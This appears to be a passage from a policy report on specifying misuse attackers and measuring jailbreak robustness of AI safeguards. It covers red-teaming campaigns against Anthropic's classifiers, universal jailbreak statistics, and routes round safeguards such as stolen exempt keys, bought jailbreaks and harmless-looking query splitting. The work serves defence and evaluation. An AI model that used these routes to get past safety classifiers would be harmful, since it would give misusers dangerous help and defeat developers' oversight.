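Without mass account bans, the totals run from 4 to 14, and seven of the twelve combinations are in the Basic band. An expert who works office hours and faces no bans scores 8. A product with such a weakness would fail at every level, like the terminal whose code took 42 hours to guess.

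The judgement about access affects the score most. Frequent bans can add ten points, more than the difference between a layman and a team of experts. To get credit for bans, a developer would have to show that they slow attackers down, for example by counting the accounts a determined tester loses. Domain skill could add a little more, since the evaluator could score multiple experts (8) if finding the jailbreak takes a jailbreak expert and recognising a correct answer takes a trained biologist.

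Time has surprisingly little effect on the score, which would have fallen only from 8 to 6 if the expert had needed six hours instead of 50. The Common Criteria scale is too coarse to register much of the progress that developers make. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. On the Common Criteria scale, a fortyfold increase from ten minutes to just under seven hours adds no points, while one from 50 hours to 2,000, nearly a year of full-time work, adds about 17.

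The smart-card table produces a similar result for a different reason. An expert who finds the jailbreak within a week on standard equipment scores 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 for discovery. The rest of the score depends on whether others can copy the method.

| | Discovery | Repetition | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy the jailbreak in under an hour | 8 | 2 | 10 | None |
| Each new attacker must be an expert and spend several days | 8 | 10 | 18 | Basic |

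To save time, smart-card evaluators sometimes work on "open samples", cards with certain protections switched off or test functions switched on. Because a real attacker might not have such samples, the evaluators add as many as nine points to the score, depending on how closely the developer guards them, and compare the result with an estimate for an attacker who has none. A jailbreak tester whose account is exempt from bans also has help that a real attacker wouldn't get. In that case, the 50 hours would understate the effort an ordinary misuser would need, and the score should allow for the exemption.

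The bands in both tables reflect experience with hardware and conventional software, and nobody has calibrated them against harm from AI misuse, so they don't establish that a 50-hour jailbreak is a "Basic" threat. The individual factors are more useful. If a developer published "expert, nine days, public knowledge, four accounts lost, copied by a layman in 20 minutes", readers could check the result and rate it on their own scale.

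### Security as cryptographers define it

Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, whereas cryptographers try to make claims about every possible attack within a stated budget. They call a scheme (*t*, *q*, *ε*)-secure if every attacker who computes for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* queries to the system succeeds with probability at most *ε*.

The definition also has to state exactly what the attacker may ask and what counts as success. For a digital signature, the attacker may ask the signer to sign *q* messages of their choice. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one, so no one has to judge how harmful the forgery is.

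If users of the passcode terminal choose four-digit codes at random from the 5,026 permitted ones and guessing is the only way in, an attacker with *q* guesses succeeds with probability *q*/5,026, so an hour's 60 guesses give about a 1.2% chance. Skill and computing power don't improve these odds, but computing power does matter when guessing an encryption key. An attacker who tries 2^80 of the 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key finds it with probability 2^−48, or about one in 280 trillion. Cryptographers say a system has *k* bits of security if the best known attack takes around 2^*k* steps.

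They also assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this rule for military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak and are hard to replace, whereas users can change a key in moments. Developers may still keep a design private, but they shouldn't count on its secrecy when they state how strong it is.

Common Criteria evaluators, by contrast, give credit for secrecy. If the 8-point jailbreak had required critical information about the classifiers, it would have scored 19, at the top of the Moderate band, and a leak of that information would have lowered the score to 8. Kerckhoffs's rule is harder to follow for chatbots because their safeguards have no small secret, like a key, that a developer can replace after a leak. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could practise on it privately, without risking a ban. A developer whose claim depends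 on attackers not having a copy should therefore say so.

### Proofs and track records

Cryptographers have two main reasons to believe that a scheme meets its definition. One is a proof that breaking the scheme would also solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. In an encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979, the sender squares the message, divides by a public number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes, and sends the remainder. To read the message, an eavesdropper has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder.

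Anyone who could do this could also find the primes. For example, if *N* = 77 and you start from 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. A code-breaking method given only the 23 has no way to determine which of the four you started from, so half the time it will return 32 or 45. If it returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so you have factored *N*. In general, a method that breaks the scheme with probability *ε* factors *N* with probability *ε*/2 in only slightly more time. If nobody can factor *N* within that time with better than a one-in-a-billion chance, nobody can break the scheme with better than a two-in-a-billion chance.

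The same calculation shows why the definition must specify which queries the attacker can make. An attacker who can persuade the recipient to decrypt chosen numbers and reveal the results has the method described and can use it to find the primes. The proof covers an eavesdropper but not this attacker.

The other reason to trust a scheme is a long record of failed attacks. AES, the standard cipher for much of the world's data since 2001, has no proof that ties it to a separate hard problem. Cryptographers trust it because they have attacked it publicly for more than twenty years without a practical break. Proofs depend on track records too, since people believe factoring is hard because researchers have long tried and failed to find a fast method. The advantage of a proof is that it lets many schemes rely on the record of one well-studied problem.

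Estimates of what attackers can do still go out of date. From February 2020, the public record for factoring a challenge number for RSA, a widely used encryption system, was 829 bits. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September 2026. Cook's *New RSA number factored* equates that size to 74 bits of security. A claim in August 2026 that no public effort could factor an 850-bit number would have been out of date within a few weeks.

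The safeguards on commercial AI models come with no proof of this kind. A proof would need an exact definition of a harmful answer, and researchers still disagree about how to score one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that all models are vulnerable in principle. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no model generalises perfectly, so it will get some requests wrong. This is a good reason to expect that jailbreaks exist, but it doesn't show how long they take to find, and CNAS accepts that developers can make them very difficult.

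Jailbreak defences have a short and mixed track record. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, though testers found narrower ones. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic reported that AISI had also jailbroken Claude Fable 5, within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

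Even the 1,700 hours amount to only about one person's working year. Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts would put the chance of finding one below about 1 in 66,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence, only if the attempts were a random sample of everything attackers might try. They were the attempts that particular people thought of at the time, so the figure can't serve as an *ε* that covers every attacker. The results also apply only to the version tested. AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack is still evidence of its security, but AI developers often replace their models and classifiers, and testers have to start again on the new ones.

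## Describing the misuse attacker and choosing whom to cover

RAND's tiers describe people who steal a model, not people who misuse one through ordinary access. A developer could still use some of RAND's method to describe misusers, but the ranking itself doesn't carry over.

### From thieves to misusers

RAND's practice of ranking operations rather than organisations is the most useful one to borrow. "Terrorist group" could mean one member with a free account and one weekend, or a funded cell that includes a chemist and works for a year. Approximate upper limits on people, time and money would separate these two cases for misuse as well as for theft.

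RAND's columns for infrastructure and access are less useful for describing misusers. An outside thief has to break in, whereas a misuser usually starts as a customer. The safeguards then have to distinguish that customer from the honest ones. Misusers differ in how many accounts they have, whose names the accounts are under, and whether any are exempt from the usual checks.

A successful thief also gets more than a misuser does, because someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. In 2024 RAND estimated that this would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A misuser gets one answer at a time, and the developer can intervene before the next. A description of a misuser therefore has to cover a series of requests, including what the person does after a refusal.

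The most important difference between theft and misuse is who benefits. RAND's tiers rank total ability, which makes sense for theft because a more capable attacker is more likely to get the weights. A more capable misuser is also more likely to get an answer, but may have less use for it. Suppose untrained people who try to make a certain weapon succeed 0.01% of the time on their own and 1% with a model's full help, while a state laboratory succeeds 90% of the time on its own and 90.5% with help. In this invented example, the model adds more to the weaker attacker's chances (about one percentage point) than to the stronger one's (half a point). There are also far more untrained people than state laboratories.

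Anthropic has applied this reasoning even to theft. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the thieves its security standard had to cover, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The standard left out state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. The stated reason was that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This may not hold for the next model, so the list has to be reviewed as models improve.

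The idea that strong attackers gain least has two exceptions. One is that a little help may let an expert make something much worse than a beginner ever could. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI thought its ChatGPT Agent might help beginners learn to make or use dangerous biological materials and might make such work easier for experts.

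The other exception is that models provide labour as well as knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the example of professional hackers who use a model to automate and scale up their attacks. These hackers already know how to break into a network, but the model lets them attack more networks at once. A large, well-organised group may be better able to use this extra capacity than a beginner. A developer therefore can't create a misuse scale simply by reversing RAND's.

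### Seven properties to state separately

If total ability is the wrong measure, a developer has to describe the attacker in more detail. Seven properties matter, and each can be stated so that someone else could check it.

| Property | Example of a checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak skill | Has found working jailbreaks for two earlier models |
| Domain skill | Has an undergraduate degree in biology but no laboratory experience |
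| Money | Can spend $5,000, including on accounts and on anything bought from others |
| Persistence | Works ten hours a week for three months and carries on after bans |
| Accounts and identity | Can open up to 20 accounts, none of them exempt from classifiers |
| Knowledge of the defences | Has read everything published but has no copy of a classifier |
| Ability to check answers | Can run code but cannot test a laboratory procedure |

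People often merge jailbreak skill and domain skill by calling an attacker "sophisticated". Jailbreak skill is skill at getting past a model's safeguards, and domain skill is skill in the field used to cause harm, such as biology or hacking. An attacker can have a lot of one and none of the other.

An attacker's budget matters partly because money can replace skill. Anthropic calculated in its May 2025 safeguards report that its top reward of $26,000 for a universal jailbreak would pay $520 an hour if the work took 50 hours. It also planned to watch for black-market prices above its own, which would give finders a reason to sell elsewhere. A buyer with $30,000 and no jailbreak skill might have the same method as an expert. A claim that limited the attacker's skill but not budget would have to count that buyer as unskilled.

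A description of an attacker's persistence must include how they respond to setbacks as well as how many hours they will spend. Two people may both be willing to spend 100 hours, but if one gives up after the first account ban and the other keeps trying, the developer's monitoring will stop the first and only delay the second.

This makes accounts one of the attacker's resources. OpenAI lists identity checks among its possible safeguards, including checks that stop a banned user from opening new accounts at scale. It suggests measuring these checks by counting how many accounts a red-teamer can create undetected with a given amount of resources. The kind of account also matters, because an attacker who steals an access key from a customer that Anthropic exempts from its real-time classifiers may not need a universal jailbreak.

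Attackers also differ in what they know about the defences. In May 2025, Anthropic said publicly that its real-time classifiers initially focused only on biological weapons, but it withheld the specific threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts. Only insiders and some partners would know those threats. If a developer's claim depends on outsiders not knowing something, the developer should say so.

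The ability to check answers is related to domain skill but partly separate from it. A beginner who asks for hacking software can run it and see within seconds whether it works, but one working in a laboratory may wait weeks for a result and then not know which of twenty steps went wrong. This ability matters because Anthropic found that most of the jailbreaks it had seen made the model's answers worse, often by a lot. In one of its public challenges, Anthropic gave participants feedback on the quality of their answers, which somebody working alone on a real weapon would not have.

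### A biologist and a jailbreaker

RAND's tiers rank attackers by their expertise in information security and, in the top tiers, in espionage and physical operations. They don't count knowledge of biology, so a skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology would rank above a trained biologist who has never tried to jailbreak a model.

For misuse, suppose the biologist is stuck on three questions, while someone without training needs answers to 40. A person with no jailbreak skill gets usable answers to 20% of questions, and a skilled jailbreaker gets them to 90%. If the questions are independent and the project needs every answer, the chances of getting them all are as follows.

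| | No jailbreak skill | Jailbreak skill |
|---|---|---|
| Trained biologist, 3 answers needed | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.9³ = 73% |
| No biology, 40 answers needed | 0.2⁴⁰, effectively zero | 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5% |

The biologist and the jailbreaker have similarly low chances, for opposite reasons. A small change in the assumptions would reverse their order. For example, the biologist's chance would be 4% if two answers were enough. Putting either of them in a higher tier would therefore be arbitrary.

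If the two work together, their chance of success is 73%. If a developer had tested the safeguards against biologists and jailbreakers separately, and both groups nearly always failed, the developer would still have no grounds for a claim about a team with one of each.

Improving the safeguards also affects these people very differently. If the skilled success rate falls from 90% to 70% per question, the jailbreaker's chance of getting all 40 answers drops from 1.5% to less than one in a million, while the team's chance only falls from 73% to 34%. Safeguards that let some questions through can therefore hinder someone who needs long and reliable help much more than someone who needs a few answers.

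A universal jailbreak changes this because one method works on most of the questions, so the questions are no longer independent. An untrained person with such a method may get 40 answers almost as easily as three, and the main difficulty becomes checking them. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 13%. The biologist would probably notice many of the errors, while the untrained person would have about two wrong steps and little idea which they were.

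In real projects, attackers can look up a missing answer in a textbook, and some mistakes don't matter. So the example is useful only for comparing attackers, and its percentages aren't estimates of risk.

### One scale or several

Grading seven properties, even with only three grades for each, would produce 3⁷ = 2,187 possible attackers, and no developer could test safeguards against more than a few of them. A single scale would also give buyers and regulators a common vocabulary, which is largely why RAND kept one.

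A single scale works better for attackers near the top. A team with $10 million can hire both a biologist and a jailbreaker, buy accounts, and pay somebody to check the answers. Such a team tends to be strong in all of these areas, so one label describes it fairly well.

At lower tiers, a single scale has to set how much of one property makes up for a lack of another. Suppose a developer scores jailbreak skill and domain skill from 0 to 8 each and adds them, as Common Criteria evaluators add points for time and expertise. The biologist and the jailbreaker each get 8, and so does a person with middling ability in both. The developer could then test the safeguards against whichever of the three was easiest to stop and claim to withstand "8-point attackers".

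A developer could reasonably compromise by describing the attacker in two parts. The first would be a tier, similar to RAND's, that combines jailbreak skill, money, persistence, accounts and knowledge of the defences. All five help an attacker to get answers, and having more of one shouldn't make that harder. The second would cover domain skill and the ability to check answers, which mainly determine how many answers the attacker needs and how good they have to be. The division isn't perfect, because a qualified biologist, for example, may find it easier to pass as a legitimate researcher and get an exemption from the classifiers.

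### Anthropic's threat model of May 2025

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report explains which misusers the company was worried about and which it had set aside. The main concern was people with a basic science or technical background who would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy at the time described these people as having funding and up to a year to invest but no specialised expertise at the start. That combination does not fit neatly into one tier on RAND's scale, because a year is the time allowed for an OC4 operation, while the lack of expertise fits OC1 at best.

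Anthropic then considered seven ways such a person might get sustained help with a weapon. These ways require quite different things of the attacker.

| Route | What the attacker would mainly need | Why Anthropic expected it to be rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | An internet search | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can repair many of them quickly |
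| Find an unpublished one | Jailbreak skill | Other people would probably find it at about the same time, and Anthropic would learn of it |
| Get an unpublished one from someone else | Money and contacts | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it adds a risk of detection |
| Exploit a trusted customer's exemption | A convincing identity or a stolen key | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers |
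| Steal the model's weights | The ability to carry out a major theft | Security controls would stop the vast majority of attackers |
| Use a copy that somebody else has stolen | Access to the copy | The thief would have to distribute it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
| Piece together help from harmless-looking questions | Probably domain skill and patience | Anthropic designed its classifiers to block this too |

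Anthropic considered the first route, which requires the least of the attacker, the most important. A company using RAND's method would ask how strong an attacker it could stop. Anthropic instead started from the weakest attacker who could do serious damage and asked how to remove the easiest way to do it.

Anthropic also aimed for less than complete prevention. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. At those rates, somebody working for eight weeks would have six to 11 such days, and might be able to ask dozens of questions on each. Anthropic could reply that the person would need advice throughout, as problems came up, and that answers obtained through the available jailbreaks would probably be worse. Patience would still help this attacker, which is another reason to state how persistent the attacker is.

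Anthropic said its protection was weaker in two kinds of case. The first is when a small amount of help is enough. For example, a non-expert might get a good plan in a short session and then carry it out over several weeks without the model. Anthropic wasn't confident about how likely this was. It argued that people with weeks to spend on a project would benefit far more from continued advice, and it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis.

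This argument is fairly convincing for the non-experts it was about, but weaker for a trained biologist, who may need only three answers. Anthropic's classifiers try to block the biologist's questions too, but the overall case for the safeguards focuses on attackers who need a lot of help, so readers shouldn't take it as a claim about experts.

The second case is an attacker who pursues chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through an approach Anthropic had not focused on. The first classifiers show how much this can matter. They covered only biological weapons, while the policy was about all four kinds, so a reader who relied on the policy's wording would have overestimated the classifiers' coverage.

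### The attackers in developers' policies

Developers' broader policies also name attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names increasingly capable users as the danger from the model rises. OpenAI defines a novice the same way in its *Preparedness Framework* and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. For the other companies, the report uses wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

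| Developer | Words that define the attacker |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)"; a "well-resourced team"; users "backed by top-tier states" |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background"; "an expert"; for cyberattacks, "small organizations" |
| Google DeepMind | "a low-resourced actor" |
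| Microsoft | "a low-skilled actor"; "a medium-skilled actor (e.g., STEM education)"; an expert with "Ph.D.-level education in related fields" |
| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" |
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" |

The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only that it matters if AI helps low-skilled people make biological weapons. Even there, companies label the same person differently. Someone with a biology degree and no further training would be a novice to OpenAI and medium-skilled to Microsoft. Google DeepMind's phrase is about resources, so it could include an expert biologist with no money. A claim that safeguards "stop novices" therefore needs a definition of "novice".

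The companies also measured help against different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those of 2023, while Amazon used whatever else was publicly available at the time. A fixed year keeps the standard from loosening as other tools improve. But a model could then count as dangerous under one policy for giving help that people can already get elsewhere, even though the same help wouldn't count under another.

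A more basic problem with using these definitions for a jailbreak claim is that most of them come from rules about when a model needs safeguards. To apply such a rule, a developer asks how much the model could help a person with, say, a STEM degree if it answered freely, so the person's jailbreak skill is irrelevant. That skill becomes crucial once the developer has added safeguards, and even a novice in biology may be an expert jailbreaker, but the policies hardly mention jailbreak skill.

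Anthropic's policy comes closest to connecting the two. Its example of a well-resourced team is a program that can spend millions of dollars and get help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. If a model could replace the rare specialists such a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. It also suggests security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, well beyond the 2025 standard, which did not cover the most capable thieves.

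However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. For these models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for weapons that aren't new, but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for the well-resourced team, so the policy names that attacker without promising that the safeguards will stop it.

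The list of named attackers also changes. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised its threshold for new weapons that May. OpenAI's definitions may soon change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

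OpenAI soon decided that Astra had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained on 1 September that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Sorting attackers by domain skill is therefore less useful. OpenAI describes its top tier for cyberattacks without mentioning the user's skill, since the model may need only a general goal. If a beginner and a professional can both give the model that goal, a claim about cyberattacks has to rest mainly on the other properties, such as jailbreak skill, accounts and persistence.

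### What real misuse shows about attackers

Real misuse cases are a useful check on these lists. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

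This state-sponsored group apparently thought a public chatbot's help was worth having, although such groups might be expected to gain little from it. The main benefit seems to have been labour. This case supports including capable groups in claims about cyberattacks, where a model can multiply what skilled people already do. It is much less informative about biological weapons, where the bottleneck may be laboratory work that a chatbot can't do.

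In August 2025, Anthropic had described a very different misuser, who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired the main parts without Claude. Both cases involved Anthropic's models and the same broad kind of harm, but the attackers were at nearly opposite ends of the range of domain skill. A claim about hacking that covered only novices, or only professionals, would leave out one of them.

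Records like these reveal some properties better than others. Domain skill often shows in a user's questions, because a beginner asks for explanations that a professional wouldn't need. A developer can also count the accounts it has linked to the attacker and see how long each one was active. Sometimes the records also show whether the attacker can check answers. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to verify its results. They could test the login details by trying them, which is much quicker than testing a biological procedure.

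Jailbreak skill is harder to judge. An attacker who spent a month developing a method may send the same prompts as one who copied it that morning. The model's developer also can't see most of the attacker's spending, how long they prepared, or what they tried on other companies' models. A person who was banned and came back under a convincing new identity may look like two people who each gave up quickly, which would make attackers seem less persistent than they are.

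The records can't directly show uplift either, since nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without the model. Anthropic inferred that the ransomware seller depended on Claude, based on the kind of help the person asked for. The inference is plausible, but the seller might have found another model or hired a programmer.

Finally, developers can report only the misusers they catch. Suppose a company detects half of all beginners but only one in 20 state-sponsored groups. If it catches 20 beginners and one state group in a year, beginners seem to outnumber state groups 20 to one. The true numbers would be about 40 beginners and 20 state groups, a ratio of two to one. People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves leave the developer no records.

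Reports of misuse are stronger evidence for adding an attacker to a claim than a lack of reports is for removing one. After the espionage campaign, a developer would need a good reason to leave state-sponsored hackers out of a claim about cyberattacks. Several years without a known case of a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon would be weaker grounds for leaving novices out, because attempts might be rare, the safeguards might be working, or the developer might have missed some cases.

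## Testing with human red-teamers

To test a claim about an attacker tier, a developer has to find testers with the same skills, time, money and access as the attacker. Suppose the claim covers one person who has already jailbroken two models, has a biology degree but no laboratory experience, can spend $5,000, works ten hours a week for three months, can open 20 accounts, and has read everything published about the defences. If the testers have less than this, the test covers a weaker attacker than the claim does.

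### From an attacker to a test plan

| Choice | Property it stands for | A match for this attacker | How testers can end up weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | Jailbreak skill and domain skill | People with both a record of jailbreaks and a biology degree | Most applicants have one skill or neither |
| Hours | Persistence | 130 hours each | Many people each spend a few hours |
| Pay | Money and motivation | A wage for the full 130 hours, plus $5,000 to spend | Only success pays, so doubtful testers leave early |
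| Accounts | Accounts and identity | 20 accounts, with bans in force | The first ban ends a tester's work |
| Information about the defences | Knowledge of the defences | Everything published | Testers spend weeks discovering what an attacker could have read |
| Feedback | Ability to check answers | A biologist's judgement, but no laboratory results | Testers drop a working method because they can't tell that it works |
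| Stopping rule | Persistence after setbacks | Success or 130 hours, whichever comes first | Testing ends after a few discouraging days |

One person has to spend all 130 hours. Thirteen testers who spend ten hours each also add up to 130, but none of them will have time to break safeguards that take 33 hours to break.

Testers can also be stronger than the attacker in the claim, for example if the developer exempts them from bans. If they fail, the result still supports the claim, since a weaker attacker would presumably fail too. If they succeed, the developer has to work out whether the attacker in the claim could have done the same without the extra help.

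The developer should set the stopping rule before the test begins. If a tester uses all 130 hours without success, the result is a lower bound, called a censored estimate. The safeguards would take more than 130 hours to break, but nobody knows how much more. If a tester succeeds after 60 hours and the developer fixes the weakness and restarts the test, a second run with no successful attack applies only to the fixed version.

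The developer also needs a pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes using the effort that red-teamers needed to model how far the safeguards would deter real misusers. A developer could decide in advance how much effort is enough for a given level of risk. The institute also describes testing safeguards separately and combining the results, because testing them all at once is often impractical. For example, a developer could time testers exempt from bans, and measure in another test how many accounts an attacker would lose over the same number of hours.

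### Anthropic's invited campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first large red-teaming campaign. The campaign tested a prototype that used one classifier to check questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another to check its answers.

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. An earlier Claude model graded the applications. The group included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and most had some experience of jailbreaking. Anthropic counted 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

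The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built and paid up to $15,000 for each report of a jailbreak, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered. An answer passed if it contained at least half the relevant detail that the same model gave without safeguards. A language model judged this against a checklist for each question. For most of the campaign, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

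This feedback made the testers stronger than the novices Anthropic was worried about, who would have no checklist. But testers limited to a single retry would be weaker than a professional hacker, who can test a program as often as necessary.

Anthropic estimated the hours from records of when people used the system, calibrated against the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual description of the campaign, "over 3,000 hours", therefore reflects the low end of that interval. The true figure could be lower still, because people may overstate their hours in surveys.

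The testers submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. They concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That conclusion depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined, since a report that passed on eight questions would have met FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters, at least at the lower standard of detail. However, Sharma and colleagues read some of the high-scoring answers and found that many matched the checklist but gave an attacker little to act on.

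One other report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the installation, which let some text reach the user after a classifier had flagged it, and they did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a robustness claim is about the whole system, and an answer that gets through because of a fault is just as useful to a misuser. Anthropic accepts in its report on its 2025 safeguards that jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures are legitimate vulnerabilities.

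The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could sell such a service, and refusing so many innocent questions makes it easier to refuse harmful ones too.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and feedback from a similar checklist. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to complete all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

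These times cover only the people who finished and leave out the hours spent by the other 335. If each of them had spent ten hours, the total would have been 3,350 hours plus the winners' 200, or nearly 890 hours per success. An attacker could plan on about 50 hours if they knew they were as good as the winners, but otherwise they would have to allow for the likelihood of never finishing.

The winners' methods also needed more work for each new question. Even after seven answers, the eighth took at least three hours of active effort. On the sixth question, testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Someone who needed answers to 32 more questions, at three hours each, would spend another 96 hours and would have to work without a grader.

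The answers that passed usually contained less than an unguarded model's. On one question they averaged 6.0 points on the checklist, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model, but on another they scored slightly higher (4.8 compared with 4.4). Anthropic noted that people generally moved on once they passed, so these scores may understate what they could have extracted. Testers paid to reach a pass mark have little reason to go beyond it, but somebody building a weapon would want the best answer available.

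Neither campaign tested the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed, which were smaller and refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic did replay a set of attacks that had worked on an early version. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the thousands of hours of testing. This is mildly reassuring, but the replayed attacks weren't designed for the new system, and people who attack it will adapt to it.

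### Campaigns against later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports four more Anthropic campaigns, each against a different system. Testers tried to get the system to answer eight questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as "universal" only if it drew answers to all eight at that standard.

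| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

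The first of these systems had the same basic design as the prototype that withstood the invited campaign, but testers found four universal jailbreaks in it. They reported taking an average of 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the testers and models had changed. This version also refused only 0.073% of real traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and that high refusal rate may be a large part of why the prototype withstood testing.

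The apparent steady progress in the table is based on small counts. If the production system had been as weak as the third system, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the first system's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the production system is stronger than the first system, and weak evidence that it is stronger than the third. The one high-risk find took 30 of the estimated 1,736 hours that testers spent on the production system.

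### What zero successes can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't mean that the chance of finding one is zero. To see how large it could be, suppose that each tester has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. One tester fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians take as the upper limit the value of *p* that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

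(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

For the invited campaign, *n* should be the 183 people who took part. The limit is then 3/183, or 1.6%, so as many as 164 out of 10,000 similar attackers could succeed. Using the 405 invitations instead would count people who hardly tried and lower the limit to 0.74%, or 74 attackers, making the system look more than twice as safe.

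The figure of 164 is a limit and not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. But the limit is loose enough to include the result of the public challenge, where four successes among 339 people correspond to 118 in 10,000. If the invited testers had each had that chance of success, all 183 would still have failed about 11% of the time. So although one campaign ended with no universal jailbreak and the other with four, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. (The 339 had already solved one question, so the success rate among everyone who entered must have been lower.)

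The limit also applies only to attackers who try about as hard as the testers did. The 183 testers spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each, which is less than the fastest winner of the public challenge needed. Some testers must have worked much longer, but Anthropic's total doesn't show how many passed 33 hours, or 50. The campaign is therefore better evidence about attackers who give up after a few days than about the attacker in the example, who works for 130 hours.

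### A few very skilled people

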